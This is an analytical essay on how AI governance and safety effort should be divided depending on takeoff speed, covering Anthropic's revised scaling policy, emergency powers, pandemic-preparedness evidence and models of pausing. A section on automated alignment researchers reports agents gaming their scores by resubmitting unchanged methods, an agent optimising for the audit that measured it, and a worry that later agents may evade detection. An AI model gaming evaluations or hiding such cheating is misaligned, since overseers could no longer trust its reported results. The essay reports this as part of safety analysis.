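European lawmakers used the time before the first group of high-risk AI duties took effect to postpone them by 16 months, almost the length of an 18-month takeoff. The duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the law that postponed them took effect on 27 July. A date set in statute can therefore change, though legislators who believed that a takeoff had begun might have decided differently.

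American opposition to data centres points the other way. Local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a press report that Cunningham and colleagues cite. People do resist AI when they feel its effects. But these residents may be worried about their own town, and it isn't clear that they would also support inspecting AI laboratories.

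Slow change can also make existing preparations obsolete. If AI causes mass unemployment or transforms the industry before becoming superhuman, an agency designed for today's companies may by then have the wrong powers or no longer exist.

The next table combines Lifland's odds with invented figures for the chance that institutions respond well. The two versions differ only in their invented figures for takeoffs that last more than three years.

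| Length of takeoff | Lifland's odds | Institutions act, if will lasts | Institutions act, if will fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 to 3 years | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Over 3 years | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| **Overall chance of a good response** | | **34.5%** | **18.5%** |

If political will fades, the overall chance of a good response falls by almost half, even though the forecast of takeoff speed is the same. A takeoff of one to three years is then more likely to bring a good response than a longer one. Both sets of figures would be hard to defend in detail, but a planner who treats every additional year as helpful has assumed, without checking, that political will does not fade.

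### How these probabilities change the division of effort

In the earlier worked example, institutional work was worth 4 in a slow takeoff because institutions had time to use it. They may not act even if they have time, so that value should be multiplied by the chance that they do. The table shows the best share of effort for technical work after this adjustment, for several probabilities of a fast takeoff. It keeps the example's other values, with a retention of 0.25 and logarithmic returns.

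| Chance that institutions act if takeoff is slow | Fast takeoff 10% likely | Fast takeoff 30% likely | Fast takeoff 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| 75% | 30% | 41% | 57% |
| 50% | 39% | 51% | 67% |
| 25% | 56% | 67% | 80% |

Someone who gives fast takeoff a 30% chance and institutions a 50% chance of acting would devote 51% of the effort to technical work. Doubling the chance of fast takeoff would raise that share to 67%, as would halving the chance that institutions act. Under constant returns, the two kinds of work are equally good when the probability of fast takeoff is 60%, but this drops to about 29% if institutions have a 50% chance of acting. If they have only a 25% chance, technical work is at least as good as sociotechnical work at every probability of fast takeoff.

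Lifland's odds can justify either the 30% column or the 60% column, depending on how long institutions need. If they can act usefully within a year, only takeoffs shorter than that count as fast, and the chance of a fast takeoff is 30%. If they need three years, the chance is 60%. Two funders who accept the same forecast could therefore choose technical shares of 34% and 50%, even if both were certain that institutions would act whenever they had time. A funder who wants a new treaty should use the 60% column, while one who wants an existing regulator to extend a reporting rule can use the 30% column or a lower one.

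The calculation assumes that institutional work loses value in proportion to the chance that institutions fail to act. This assumption suits a project such as training inspectors, who are of little use if nobody creates an agency, but not work meant to make action more likely. Briefing legislators may achieve most when the chance that they act is near 50%, because a little persuasion can then change the result, and very little when they have already made up their minds. A funder who doubts that institutions will act therefore has reason to spend less on work that depends on their acting, but may have reason to spend more on persuading them.

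## Which institutional preparations keep their value in a fast takeoff

Institutions built from scratch during a fast takeoff would probably be ready too late, but people can finish a lot of institutional work beforehand. The retention of such work, meaning the share of its slow-takeoff value that it keeps in a fast takeoff, depends mainly on what officials and companies still have to decide once takeoff is under way. A rule already in force leaves them nothing to decide, an emergency power requires someone to decide to invoke it, and a draft treaty leaves almost everything undecided.

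Preparations can also lose their value before takeoff, when a government repeals them or the technology changes. Takeoff speed still matters in these cases because a slow takeoff leaves time to repair the damage. Suppose a reporting law has a 60% chance of surviving until takeoff and is worth 4 at either speed if it does. If legislators repeal it first, they have a 50% chance of restoring it in a slow takeoff and no chance in a fast one. The law is then worth 3.2 on average in a slow takeoff and 2.4 in a fast one, so it keeps 75% of its value if takeoff is fast.

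### Rules in force and secured systems

Some measures, such as whistleblower protection, work on the first day of takeoff because companies already follow them. An employee who notices something dangerous in the middle of a three-month takeoff can report it at once if the law covers them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that California's new protection for people who disclose catastrophic risks applies only to staff whose job is to assess or manage those risks. An engineer who trains models might not qualify, and nobody would have time to widen the law.

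Rules also go out of date. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, changing the $100 million threshold would have required another bill. At ten times today's pace, those few months of progress would take about two weeks.

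Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, since agencies can update a definition faster than legislatures can. But a new government can easily drop a rule that officials can easily change. Under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

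Statutes last longer because Congress passes so few of them; only 27 bills became law in 2023. The most durable arrangement is probably for a statute to create the duty and an agency to update the numbers. The difficulty of passing laws can also hinder preparation. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. If the ban had passed, Congress would probably not have reversed it, and California's law would have been unenforceable in any takeoff during that decade.

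Reports published at fixed intervals can miss a fast takeoff altogether. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months. If reports come every six months, a three-month takeoff that is equally likely to begin at any time has a 50% chance of starting and ending between two reports. A duty to report particular events, such as a serious incident, avoids this problem.

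Computer security needs no new decision either, once engineers have installed it. It preserves a company's choice not to release a model, which the company would lose if someone stole the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. But security only stops the attackers it was designed for. Anthropic (2026), announcing its revised policy, cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. If a fast takeoff gives ordinary criminals the skills of state hackers within months, defences that were adequate when it began may fail before it ends.

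### What sets off a trigger, and how long it takes

A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that brings a prepared response into effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest agreeing on one that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. They hope this would provide an obvious warning point, which gradual progress otherwise lacks. Their example would come fairly early, since by the earlier calculation that much automation would only double the speed of research.

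The response still takes time to start. Suppose tests take six weeks, outside reviewers need four weeks to confirm the results, and companies need two weeks to comply. The response would then begin after 12 weeks, which leaves one week of a three-month takeoff but 85% of an 18-month one. If rehearsals cut the whole process to two weeks, 85% of the three-month takeoff would remain. Rehearsals are therefore worth far more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, which is unusual for institutional work.

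Anthropic's experience suggests that measurement may cause the longest delay. The company found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests don't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish. A nine-month trial finishes one model behind if companies release a new model every nine months, and six behind if they release one every six weeks.

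One remedy is to decide beforehand who has to prove what. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required evidence that a model was far enough below a threshold, so doubt counted in favour of more safeguards. How much doubt should be enough depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a missed threshold does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the response should begin once the chance that a model has crossed the threshold exceeds about 5%. Companies and governments are more likely to accept such a low bar if the response is cheap and easy to reverse, like a two-week halt with extra monitoring, than if it is a year-long shutdown.

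### The pledge that lapsed

A trigger is also useless if the people who promised to respond change their minds. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, tying capability levels to required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that version as stating that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company couldn't keep up with its safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that pledge.

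The pledge had always been conditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe an escape clause in a footnote that in 2023 applied only to an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal account, adds that the company could always revise the policy, but acknowledges that people could easily think the promise was binding. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

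Anthropic gave three main reasons for the revision: the thresholds were ambiguous, governments had been slow to act on safety, and one company could not achieve some of the stronger safeguards alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. The policy says that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic dropped the pledge because of consequences it expected but had not yet faced.

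Anthropic's remaining promise is to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have an extremely capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Both conditions are harder to meet in a fast takeoff. A two-month lead might then mean a huge gap in capability, but a rival two months behind will still catch up soon in calendar time. Evidence about rivals' safety measures also takes time to collect, and any rival could invalidate it by training a new model.

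Version 3.0 also moved one trigger later. Previously, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. In the earlier formula for an accelerating takeoff, the pace reaches twice its original level eight months before it reaches ten times that level. The two measures use different baselines, so eight months is only a rough guide to how much warning the new threshold would give.

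Version 3.0 kept the safeguards Anthropic had already installed, including filters that block dangerous requests and controls on access to its models. The company activated them in May 2025 and promises to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do. Williams and Freund stress that the revision lowers no existing protections and weakens only commitments to stronger future ones.

The pledge also had effects that outlasted it. Anthropic says the pledge pushed staff to build the filters, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Eleven other companies have now published such frameworks, which influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they worry that other companies will use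 the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

This is one voluntary policy at one company, so it is weak evidence about laws, which companies can't rewrite. But it suggests that a planner should give little weight to promises of expensive future restraint, and much more to protections that a company has already paid for. Anthropic had also revised the replacement policy three times by 26 May.

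### Emergency powers in the wrong hands

An emergency power may need only one signature, so misuse is a bigger threat to it than delay. Governments have long considered such powers useful against fast dangers, and many proposals for AI governance relied on them. Winter and Bullock deliberately left broader emergency powers out of their recommendations, citing a dispute in which the US Department of War, in their view, seemed to be punishing Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. The department used or threatened to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. Yet in a real emergency, a government might need those same powers to quickly cut a company out of defence supply chains or force it to change a model.

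An emergency power that a government can use quickly may still have low retention if misuse is more likely in a fast takeoff. Suppose the power is worth 4 if the government uses it well and −4 if it uses it to crush rivals. In a slow takeoff, courts and legislators have time to object, so the chance of misuse is 10%, compared with 30% in a fast one. The expected value of the power is then 3.2 in a slow takeoff and 1.6 in a fast one, which gives a retention of 0.5. If the chance of misuse in a fast takeoff were more than 50%, the world would be better off without the power in that scenario.

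Expiry dates and narrow triggers reduce this danger if someone can enforce them in time. Winter and Bullock suggest a safeguard that doesn't need a court hearing, which is a law that lets officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. It would depend on technical work to build tests for such refusals, and on the government obeying the law before the emergency starts. Carlsmith's worry about who would run an international regime of restraint also applies to national emergency powers.

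### What is left when a plan fails

New statutes and treaties need the most deliberation, and a ready draft may help less than it seems. In *AI Governance*, an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2020) predicts that any plan for international control of AI written many years in advance is "almost guaranteed to fail". He still recommends making such plans because people benefit from the planning itself.

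In Dafoe's model, research creates *assets* that later help people make important decisions well. Some are ideas, such as technical solutions and strategic insights. Others are people who understand the problem, and the relationships and reputation that make leaders listen to them. He estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the answers it produces. For technical safety research, he estimates that the answers account for more of the value, but still less than half.

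Dafoe's example is nuclear weapons. In 1913 the novelist H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for international control. But when governments tried to negotiate it in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on details nobody could have planned for, including espionage, Soviet-American bargaining and the opinions of a few officials. The most serious proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost stopped it, and Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan at the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that experts should be ready to adapt their knowledge and should have the trust of those in power. The negotiations failed even with such experts involved, so the case is better evidence that plans go out of date than that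 good advisers are enough.

Dafoe's assets also differ in how well they would keep their value in a fast takeoff. An expert whom a minister already trusts can help on the first day, but a fellowship that attracts students may take ten years to have much effect. Suppose the written answers make up 20% of the assets' total value and become worthless, present expertise and authority make up 40% and keep four fifths of their value, and future growth of the field makes up the other 40% and keeps a tenth. Together, the assets would then keep 36% of their value. A research programme would keep more if it spent less on recruiting students and more on placing its experienced people.

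Governments are short of AI experts. Winter and Bullock note that companies can offer salaries orders of magnitude higher, and that American public hiring is slow and outdated. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, but they think even Britain's funding is far too low. They propose a reserve of private-sector experts whom the government could call in during an emergency. But in a fast takeoff, many of these experts would be busy at the companies under investigation, so the reserve would need members with no stake in the outcome.

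Who holds office is one of the few things that could matter more in a fast takeoff. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that political terms last years and that replacing an official or a chief executive can take months. Suppose an official has a four-year term and takeoff is equally likely to begin at any point in it. The official has a 94% chance of still being in post at the end of a three-month takeoff, about 63% for an 18-month one, and none for a five-year one. Helping a responsible person into office might therefore be worth more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. An irresponsible official is also more likely to stay in post throughout, so the harm from a bad appointment grows too.

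### What can wait for AI help

Doing a task by hand now may be a waste if AI systems will soon be able to do it cheaply. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery: if AI greatly speeds it up, today's manual searches will matter only until then. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also postpone most preparation for nanotechnology and for technologies that change people's preferences, since these will probably come late. A few experts should still study them.

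One reason to start preparations early is that some dangers may arrive before the AI that could help with them. For instance, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and a later superintelligence couldn't restore the old balance of power if the same group controlled it. Another reason is that some opportunities will close. Machine-learning researchers can now influence companies by refusing to work for reckless ones. They will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs, so any collective agreement among them has to come before then.

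Time lags also limit how much AI can help with institutional work. Suppose a treaty between two governments takes three months to draft and nine to negotiate. If AI drafts it in a week, the total falls from 12 months to a little over nine. Preparing a draft in advance would then save only that week, while an agreement in principle between the governments could save most of the nine months. Advance work on texts therefore loses much of its value in a fast takeoff, and more than work on relationships does.

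Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first. In principle, the United States and China could each promise the other a share of power and resources if it wins the race. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a guaranteed 20% is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of everything. Once one country has won, it has no reason to sign such an agreement. It may also have no reason to keep one it signed earlier, so the agreement has little value without a way to enforce it against a much stronger winner. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI will eventually help make such commitments credible. Until it does, the agreement might fail in a fast takeoff even if both sides signed it years earlier.

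Officials also need permission to use AI before it can help them. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best models available to the public. They recommend acting now to change security and procurement rules and train staff. These preparations are more valuable in a fast takeoff, because a few months without good advice would be a small part of a five-year takeoff but could be all of a three-month one.

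### Building capacity before choosing the rules

In *Radical Optionality*, published on 20 April 2026, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. They think AI could be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, but that nobody knows what risks it will bring or how best to manage them. They recommend reporting rules, whistleblower protection, better hiring, government testing of models, security standards and secure channels for sharing information between agencies. Bullock (2026) repeated the argument in July.

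Some argue that governments should spend almost without limit on institutional preparations for a fast takeoff, because even a measure with only a 5% chance of improving so large a transition would justify its cost many times over. That may be right about money, but qualified people are also scarce, and a safety expert who spends two years on a useless measure isn't available for a useful one.

Companies have little reason to fight the strategy, which gives it a political advantage. In *Import AI 456*, Clark (2026), who works for Anthropic, endorsed every recommendation. When the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on its reporting rule, OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but didn't object to the basic idea.

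Preparations that postpone the most important decision are weak in a fast takeoff. Winter and Bullock warn that if governments start building capacity only when the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. The same is true of legislation. Suppose a well-staffed agency can stop a dangerous training run only if the legislature first gives it the power, and the chance of that happening is 80% in a five-year takeoff but 10% in a three-month one. The agency then keeps only about 13% of its value for this task in the faster takeoff, however good its staff are.

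Winter and Bullock support if-then rules, which legislators pass in advance but which take effect only when a specified condition is met. An agency with such a rule could act at once, so its staff and information would keep far more of their value. Adding these rules would make the strategy less neutral and more controversial, because legislators would have to agree on a drastic response before anyone had proved it necessary. Still, that debate is worth having early for anyone who expects a fast takeoff.

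### Evidence from COVID-19 and natural disasters

Nobody can test preparations for an AI takeoff, but there is evidence of how preparations for other emergencies performed. In 2019, just before COVID-19, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and both later suffered heavy losses.

In a 2022 study in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared several such preparedness scores with estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. After adjusting for differences such as the age of the population, they found no meaningful link between the scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and trust between people predicted infections better. If the link is causal, raising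 trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented about 13% of infections, and raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level might have prevented about 40%.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023), writing in *BMJ Global Health*, reached a more favourable result using age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number. By that measure, countries with higher scores on the index tended to lose fewer people. A high score didn't guarantee a good response, however, as the United States did much worse than its score would predict. Preparedness may have helped on average, but the result depends on how researchers measure the outcome.

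Both studies compare countries that differ in many ways, so neither can prove causation. The analogy with AI is also loose. The pandemic lasted for years, which gave badly prepared governments time to improvise, and AI companies, unlike a virus, can lobby against regulation. Still, the American case fits the distinction between having a capacity and deciding to use it. Laboratories and trained staff count towards a country's score even if leaders ignore them or the public doesn't trust their advice.

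Research on natural disasters gives stronger evidence that preparation saves more than it costs. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined American county data on disaster damage, federal spending and presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in future damage. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster, but not for preparedness spending.

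The $15 is an average for hazards that recur, so officials know roughly where the next flood or storm will strike and what it will do. There are no past AI takeoffs to learn from in this way. Some disaster preparation is also physical and works without any decision on the day. A strengthened building protects the people inside it this way, as do secured model weights, while an evacuation plan needs someone to give the order. The average doesn't separate the contributions of these two kinds of preparation, so applying it to a draft treaty would be a mistake.

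The finding about voters probably transfers better. If people reward politicians for responding to a disaster they can see, governments will tend to underfund preparations for one they can't, and may cut them in quiet years. A funder can partly correct this by paying for work that governments neglect, such as running rehearsals and keeping thresholds up to date. But only governments can keep a law in force, so its supporters have to defend it whenever the budget or the government changes.

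### Retention by type of preparation

The worked example gave institutional work a single retention of 0.25, but a community has some control over this number. Suppose a fifth of the slow-takeoff value of its institutional work comes from measures with a retention of 0.8, and the rest from measures with a retention of 0.1. Overall retention is then 0.24. If the community shifts its effort so that each kind provides half the value, retention rises to 0.45.

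The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence and arguments above. Low means retention below about 0.25, middle means 0.25 to 0.6, and high means above 0.6. The ratings apply to a takeoff of about three months to a year, and most would be lower for one lasting a few weeks. A high rating doesn't mean a measure is important, since a minor rule can keep nearly all of its small value.

| Preparation | What it still needs once takeoff begins | What could destroy its value | Retention (judgement) |
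|---|---|---|---|
| Installed security and monitoring | Maintenance | Attackers who improve faster than the defences | High |
| Legal duties that companies already follow | Enforcement | Obsolete definitions, repeal before takeoff | High |
| Responsible people already in office | Good information and advice | Replacement just before takeoff | High, possibly above 1 |
| If-then rules with legal force and a rehearsed response | A measurement and an order | Ambiguous tests, slow reviewers | Middle to high |
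| Experts whom leaders already trust | A request for advice | Leaders who ignore them, conflicts of interest | Middle to high |
| Emergency powers | An order from the executive | Misuse, lack of oversight | Middle |
| Reports at fixed intervals | Someone to read them and act | Intervals longer than the takeoff | Low to middle |
| Regulators with staff but no power to intervene | A new law | Delay | Low |
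| Voluntary pledges of costly restraint | A company's decision to fall behind | Competition, revision of the pledge | Low |
| Draft statutes and unsigned treaties | Votes or negotiations | Delay, changed circumstances, drafting by AI | Low |
| Recruiting students and other long-term growth | Years of training | Too little time | Low |

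## How the two kinds of work affect each other and the speed of takeoff

A safety method helps only if companies use it, so the value of technical work depends partly on whether institutional work succeeds. Companies and governments also partly decide how fast AI develops, so they can change the probability of a fast takeoff. The worked example left out both effects to keep the arithmetic short. It used separate values for the two kinds of work and a fixed probability of a fast takeoff.

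### When success needs both

Let T be the chance that researchers find a technical solution in time, and let A be the chance that every company that matters adopts it, given that it exists. If safety requires both:

chance of success = T × A

With T at 0.5 and A at 0.2, the chance of success is 10%. Raising T by 0.1 increases it to 12%, while raising A by 0.1 increases it to 15%. Institutional work is then the better choice unless raising A takes more than 2.5 times as much effort as raising T by the same amount. Raising both by 0.1 gives 18%, a gain of 8 percentage points, which is one more than the sum of the separate gains.

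This weakens the argument that institutions will fail in a fast takeoff and so only technical research can help. If a fast takeoff cuts A from 0.2 to 0.05, ten more points of T add only half a point to the chance of success. Technical work keeps its value in a fast takeoff only if companies would adopt the results without outside pressure.

Technical work can also raise A, and sociotechnical work can raise T. An engineer who makes a known method cheaper may raise A from 0.2 to 0.3 without changing T. That adds the same 5 points as a successful campaign for a law. The AI Futures Project's proposed rule reserving a minimum share of compute for safety research would mainly raise T.

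For some dangers, one barrier is enough. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon with an AI model's help fails if the model refuses, and also fails if the DNA supplier rejects the order. Let T now be the chance that the model's safeguards hold, and A the chance that the supplier's screening does. If the two fail independently:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − T) × (1 − A)

| | Now | T up 10 points | A up 10 points |
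|---|---|---|---|
| Success needs both | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| Either is enough | 60% | 68% | 65% |

If raising either factor by a point costs the same, effort should go to the weaker factor when success needs both, and to the stronger one when either is enough. A funder who thinks these two cases are equally likely would be indifferent here, because the average gain is 5 points whichever factor they fund.

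Loss of control mostly fits the first row, since one careless company could cause it even if the others have a solution. A worldwide halt substitutes for a technical solution while it lasts, but development can't safely resume until someone finds one.

### Agents that do alignment research

AI systems may soon do much of the technical work themselves. If that raised T to 0.9, raising A by ten points would add 9 points to the chance of success, while raising T by another ten would still add only 2. On this argument, automation will displace human technical researchers, who should move to institutional work while they can still be useful there.

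Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether language models can help alignment researchers as much as they already help build their successors. Several experiments suggest that they can do at least part of the work. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, presented an agent that needs little human help to repair failures such as sycophancy, which is agreeing with users instead of telling the truth. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported that agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

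A broader test followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair ten failures in small, publicly available models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received the model's scores on three to five public tests. It then tried again, and could also read the other agents' results. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method was rejected if it clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

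The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic, they closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

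Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers had one attempt and never saw a test result. The agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is partly due to luck. The study shows that easily repeated trial and error can beat a good first guess, but not how the agents would compare with a team of experts who could also run 150 experiments.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 optimised for the same kind of automated audit that measured the result, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

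### What the agents can't measure

Agents can improve a score only if somebody has built a test. New or very rare failures may have no test, and there is none for the failures Wentworth worries about, where a model learns to give persuasive wrong answers. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on such problems, because people who judge the work badly will accept its errors.

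Harder failures may also take longer to observe. An agent can try hundreds of methods if each takes half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability. But capability researchers have a similar problem, since they can't quickly test whether a model can do a week's work.

These limits change how automation affects the balance. T can be split into the chance of fixing the failures that tests can measure and the chance of fixing the rest. If each is 0.7, T is about 0.5. With A at 0.2, raising the chance of fixing the unmeasured failures by ten points adds 1.4 points to the chance of success. If agents raise the chance of fixing the measurable failures to 0.95, the same ten points add 1.9, and ten more points of adoption add about 6.7 instead of 4.9. Automation therefore makes adoption and human work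 on unmeasured failures more valuable, while human work on measurable failures loses most of its value.

Somebody also has to check the agents for cheating. Chen and colleagues caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly when agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to score better by chance. At that rate, a search with 150 attempts contains three or four cheats, and one of them would probably win if cheating scored better than honest work. In the study, only one cheat reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and later ones might.

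### Whether early human research still matters

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents benefit from human guidance. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups performed about equally well. This seems to support the displacement argument, since the agents apparently didn't need an expert to direct them. But the agents relied heavily on what experts had already written. Every run began with a survey of published research, and when the researchers removed the survey in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29% to 21%. The size of the drop is uncertain because they compared only single runs, but 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy built on one published technique.

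That fits the case for unfinished agendas in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, although the published work on sycophancy was already practical and most theoretical agendas aren't. One reader objected that AI agents will pursue an agenda only if the leaders of AI companies, or the agents themselves, think it worthwhile, so researchers should spend more effort on making their ideas credible and easy to explain. Another replied that outsiders can direct publicly available models themselves. A third doubted that this would last, because companies might stop selling access to their best models. If progress accelerates, outsiders who are only 90 days behind could be working with far weaker systems.

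The essay's critics also questioned how much an unfinished agenda is worth. One guessed that short timelines reduce the value of long-term research by a factor of ten, and feared that a flawed agenda would mislead AI researchers. Another expected the AI assistants to be untrustworthy and concluded that only governance could prevent disaster. Distrust of AI assistants is a good reason to do technical work on ways of checking their results. It supports relying on governance alone only if nobody can develop such checks in time.

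The practical advice was that projects that mostly need engineering can wait until AI makes engineering cheap, while people should learn now to supervise large numbers of agents and judge whether an approach is sound. A funder who follows this advice would shift technical spending toward work such as new tests and verification methods before cutting the total.

### Models in which speed is a choice

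More time could raise both T and A. If a longer takeoff raised each by ten percentage points in the first example, the chance of success would rise from 10% to 18%. An institution that slows development might therefore achieve more than one that only promotes adoption.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines such choices in four working papers dated November 2026. Gan is the sole author, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the drafts, and then checked the output. All four papers use the 18-month takeoff scenario described earlier, in which safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. The *hazard* is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet:

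hazard = (state danger + step danger × speed) × e^(−S)

State danger comes from using a model of a given capability, so it builds up every month the model is in use. Step danger comes from training a stronger model that nobody yet understands. A slower laboratory takes the same steps over more months, so its total step danger stays the same while its state danger grows. Slowing down gradually therefore helps only if safety researchers learn enough in the extra time. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later hazard.

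Gan's model assumes that, at the usual level of spending, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of later hazard. Gan chose this figure, which nobody has measured, so that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Both percentages are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Because the model assumes that a pause would work, it can't be used to test whether one would, only to work out what else would be true if it did.

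### When a pause lowers the risk

If the laboratory moves its capability compute to safety research during those 12 months and then develops at the original speed, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's scenario falls to 15%. Pausing at the very start is usually best, because early knowledge protects all later development. Waiting until about month nine is better if stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end of takeoff and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete.

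If safety research achieves nothing, slowing takeoff can do harm. In that case, limits on research compute that stretch takeoff from 18 to 30 months raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer. A rule that makes researchers use an older AI model raises that probability by 16.8 percentage points, because it slows development most when the danger is greatest.

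A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, even if nobody learned anything during it. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. By Gan's equations, the rest of takeoff would last about 11 months instead of 18. This benefit disappears if faster steps are more dangerous than slow ones, which is the usual worry about a compute overhang. Institutions that need to respond during takeoff would also have about seven fewer months to do so. A rule limiting research compute after the pause could prevent this faster takeoff.

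A laboratory can also do more safety research without slowing down by diverting compute from its customers. In the case Gan considers, the laboratory uses over a third of its total compute for safety at first and much less later. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was lower to begin with. Customers lose about 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff.

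Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute depends on how the laboratory uses its compute now. In Gan's main case, the compute should come from customers, but it should come from capability research if that research uses more than about 64% of the laboratory's compute. According to one leading company's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending goes to something other than paying customers. A real company may therefore exceed the 64% threshold, unlike the laboratory in Gan's main case.

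### How competition and safety research affect speed

In a race, the speed of takeoff depends on the choices of all the laboratories. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three laboratories that are each more likely to become the commercial leader if they finish early. A catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three, but each accounts for only part of the danger its own speed creates. They put half of their compute into capability research, finish takeoff in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe.

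A common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint profits would reduce the research share to 0.06%, which is close to a halt, stretch takeoff to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. If the rule could delay takeoff by at most a year, the risk would be 47%. If only one laboratory adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the overall risk falls only to 57%.

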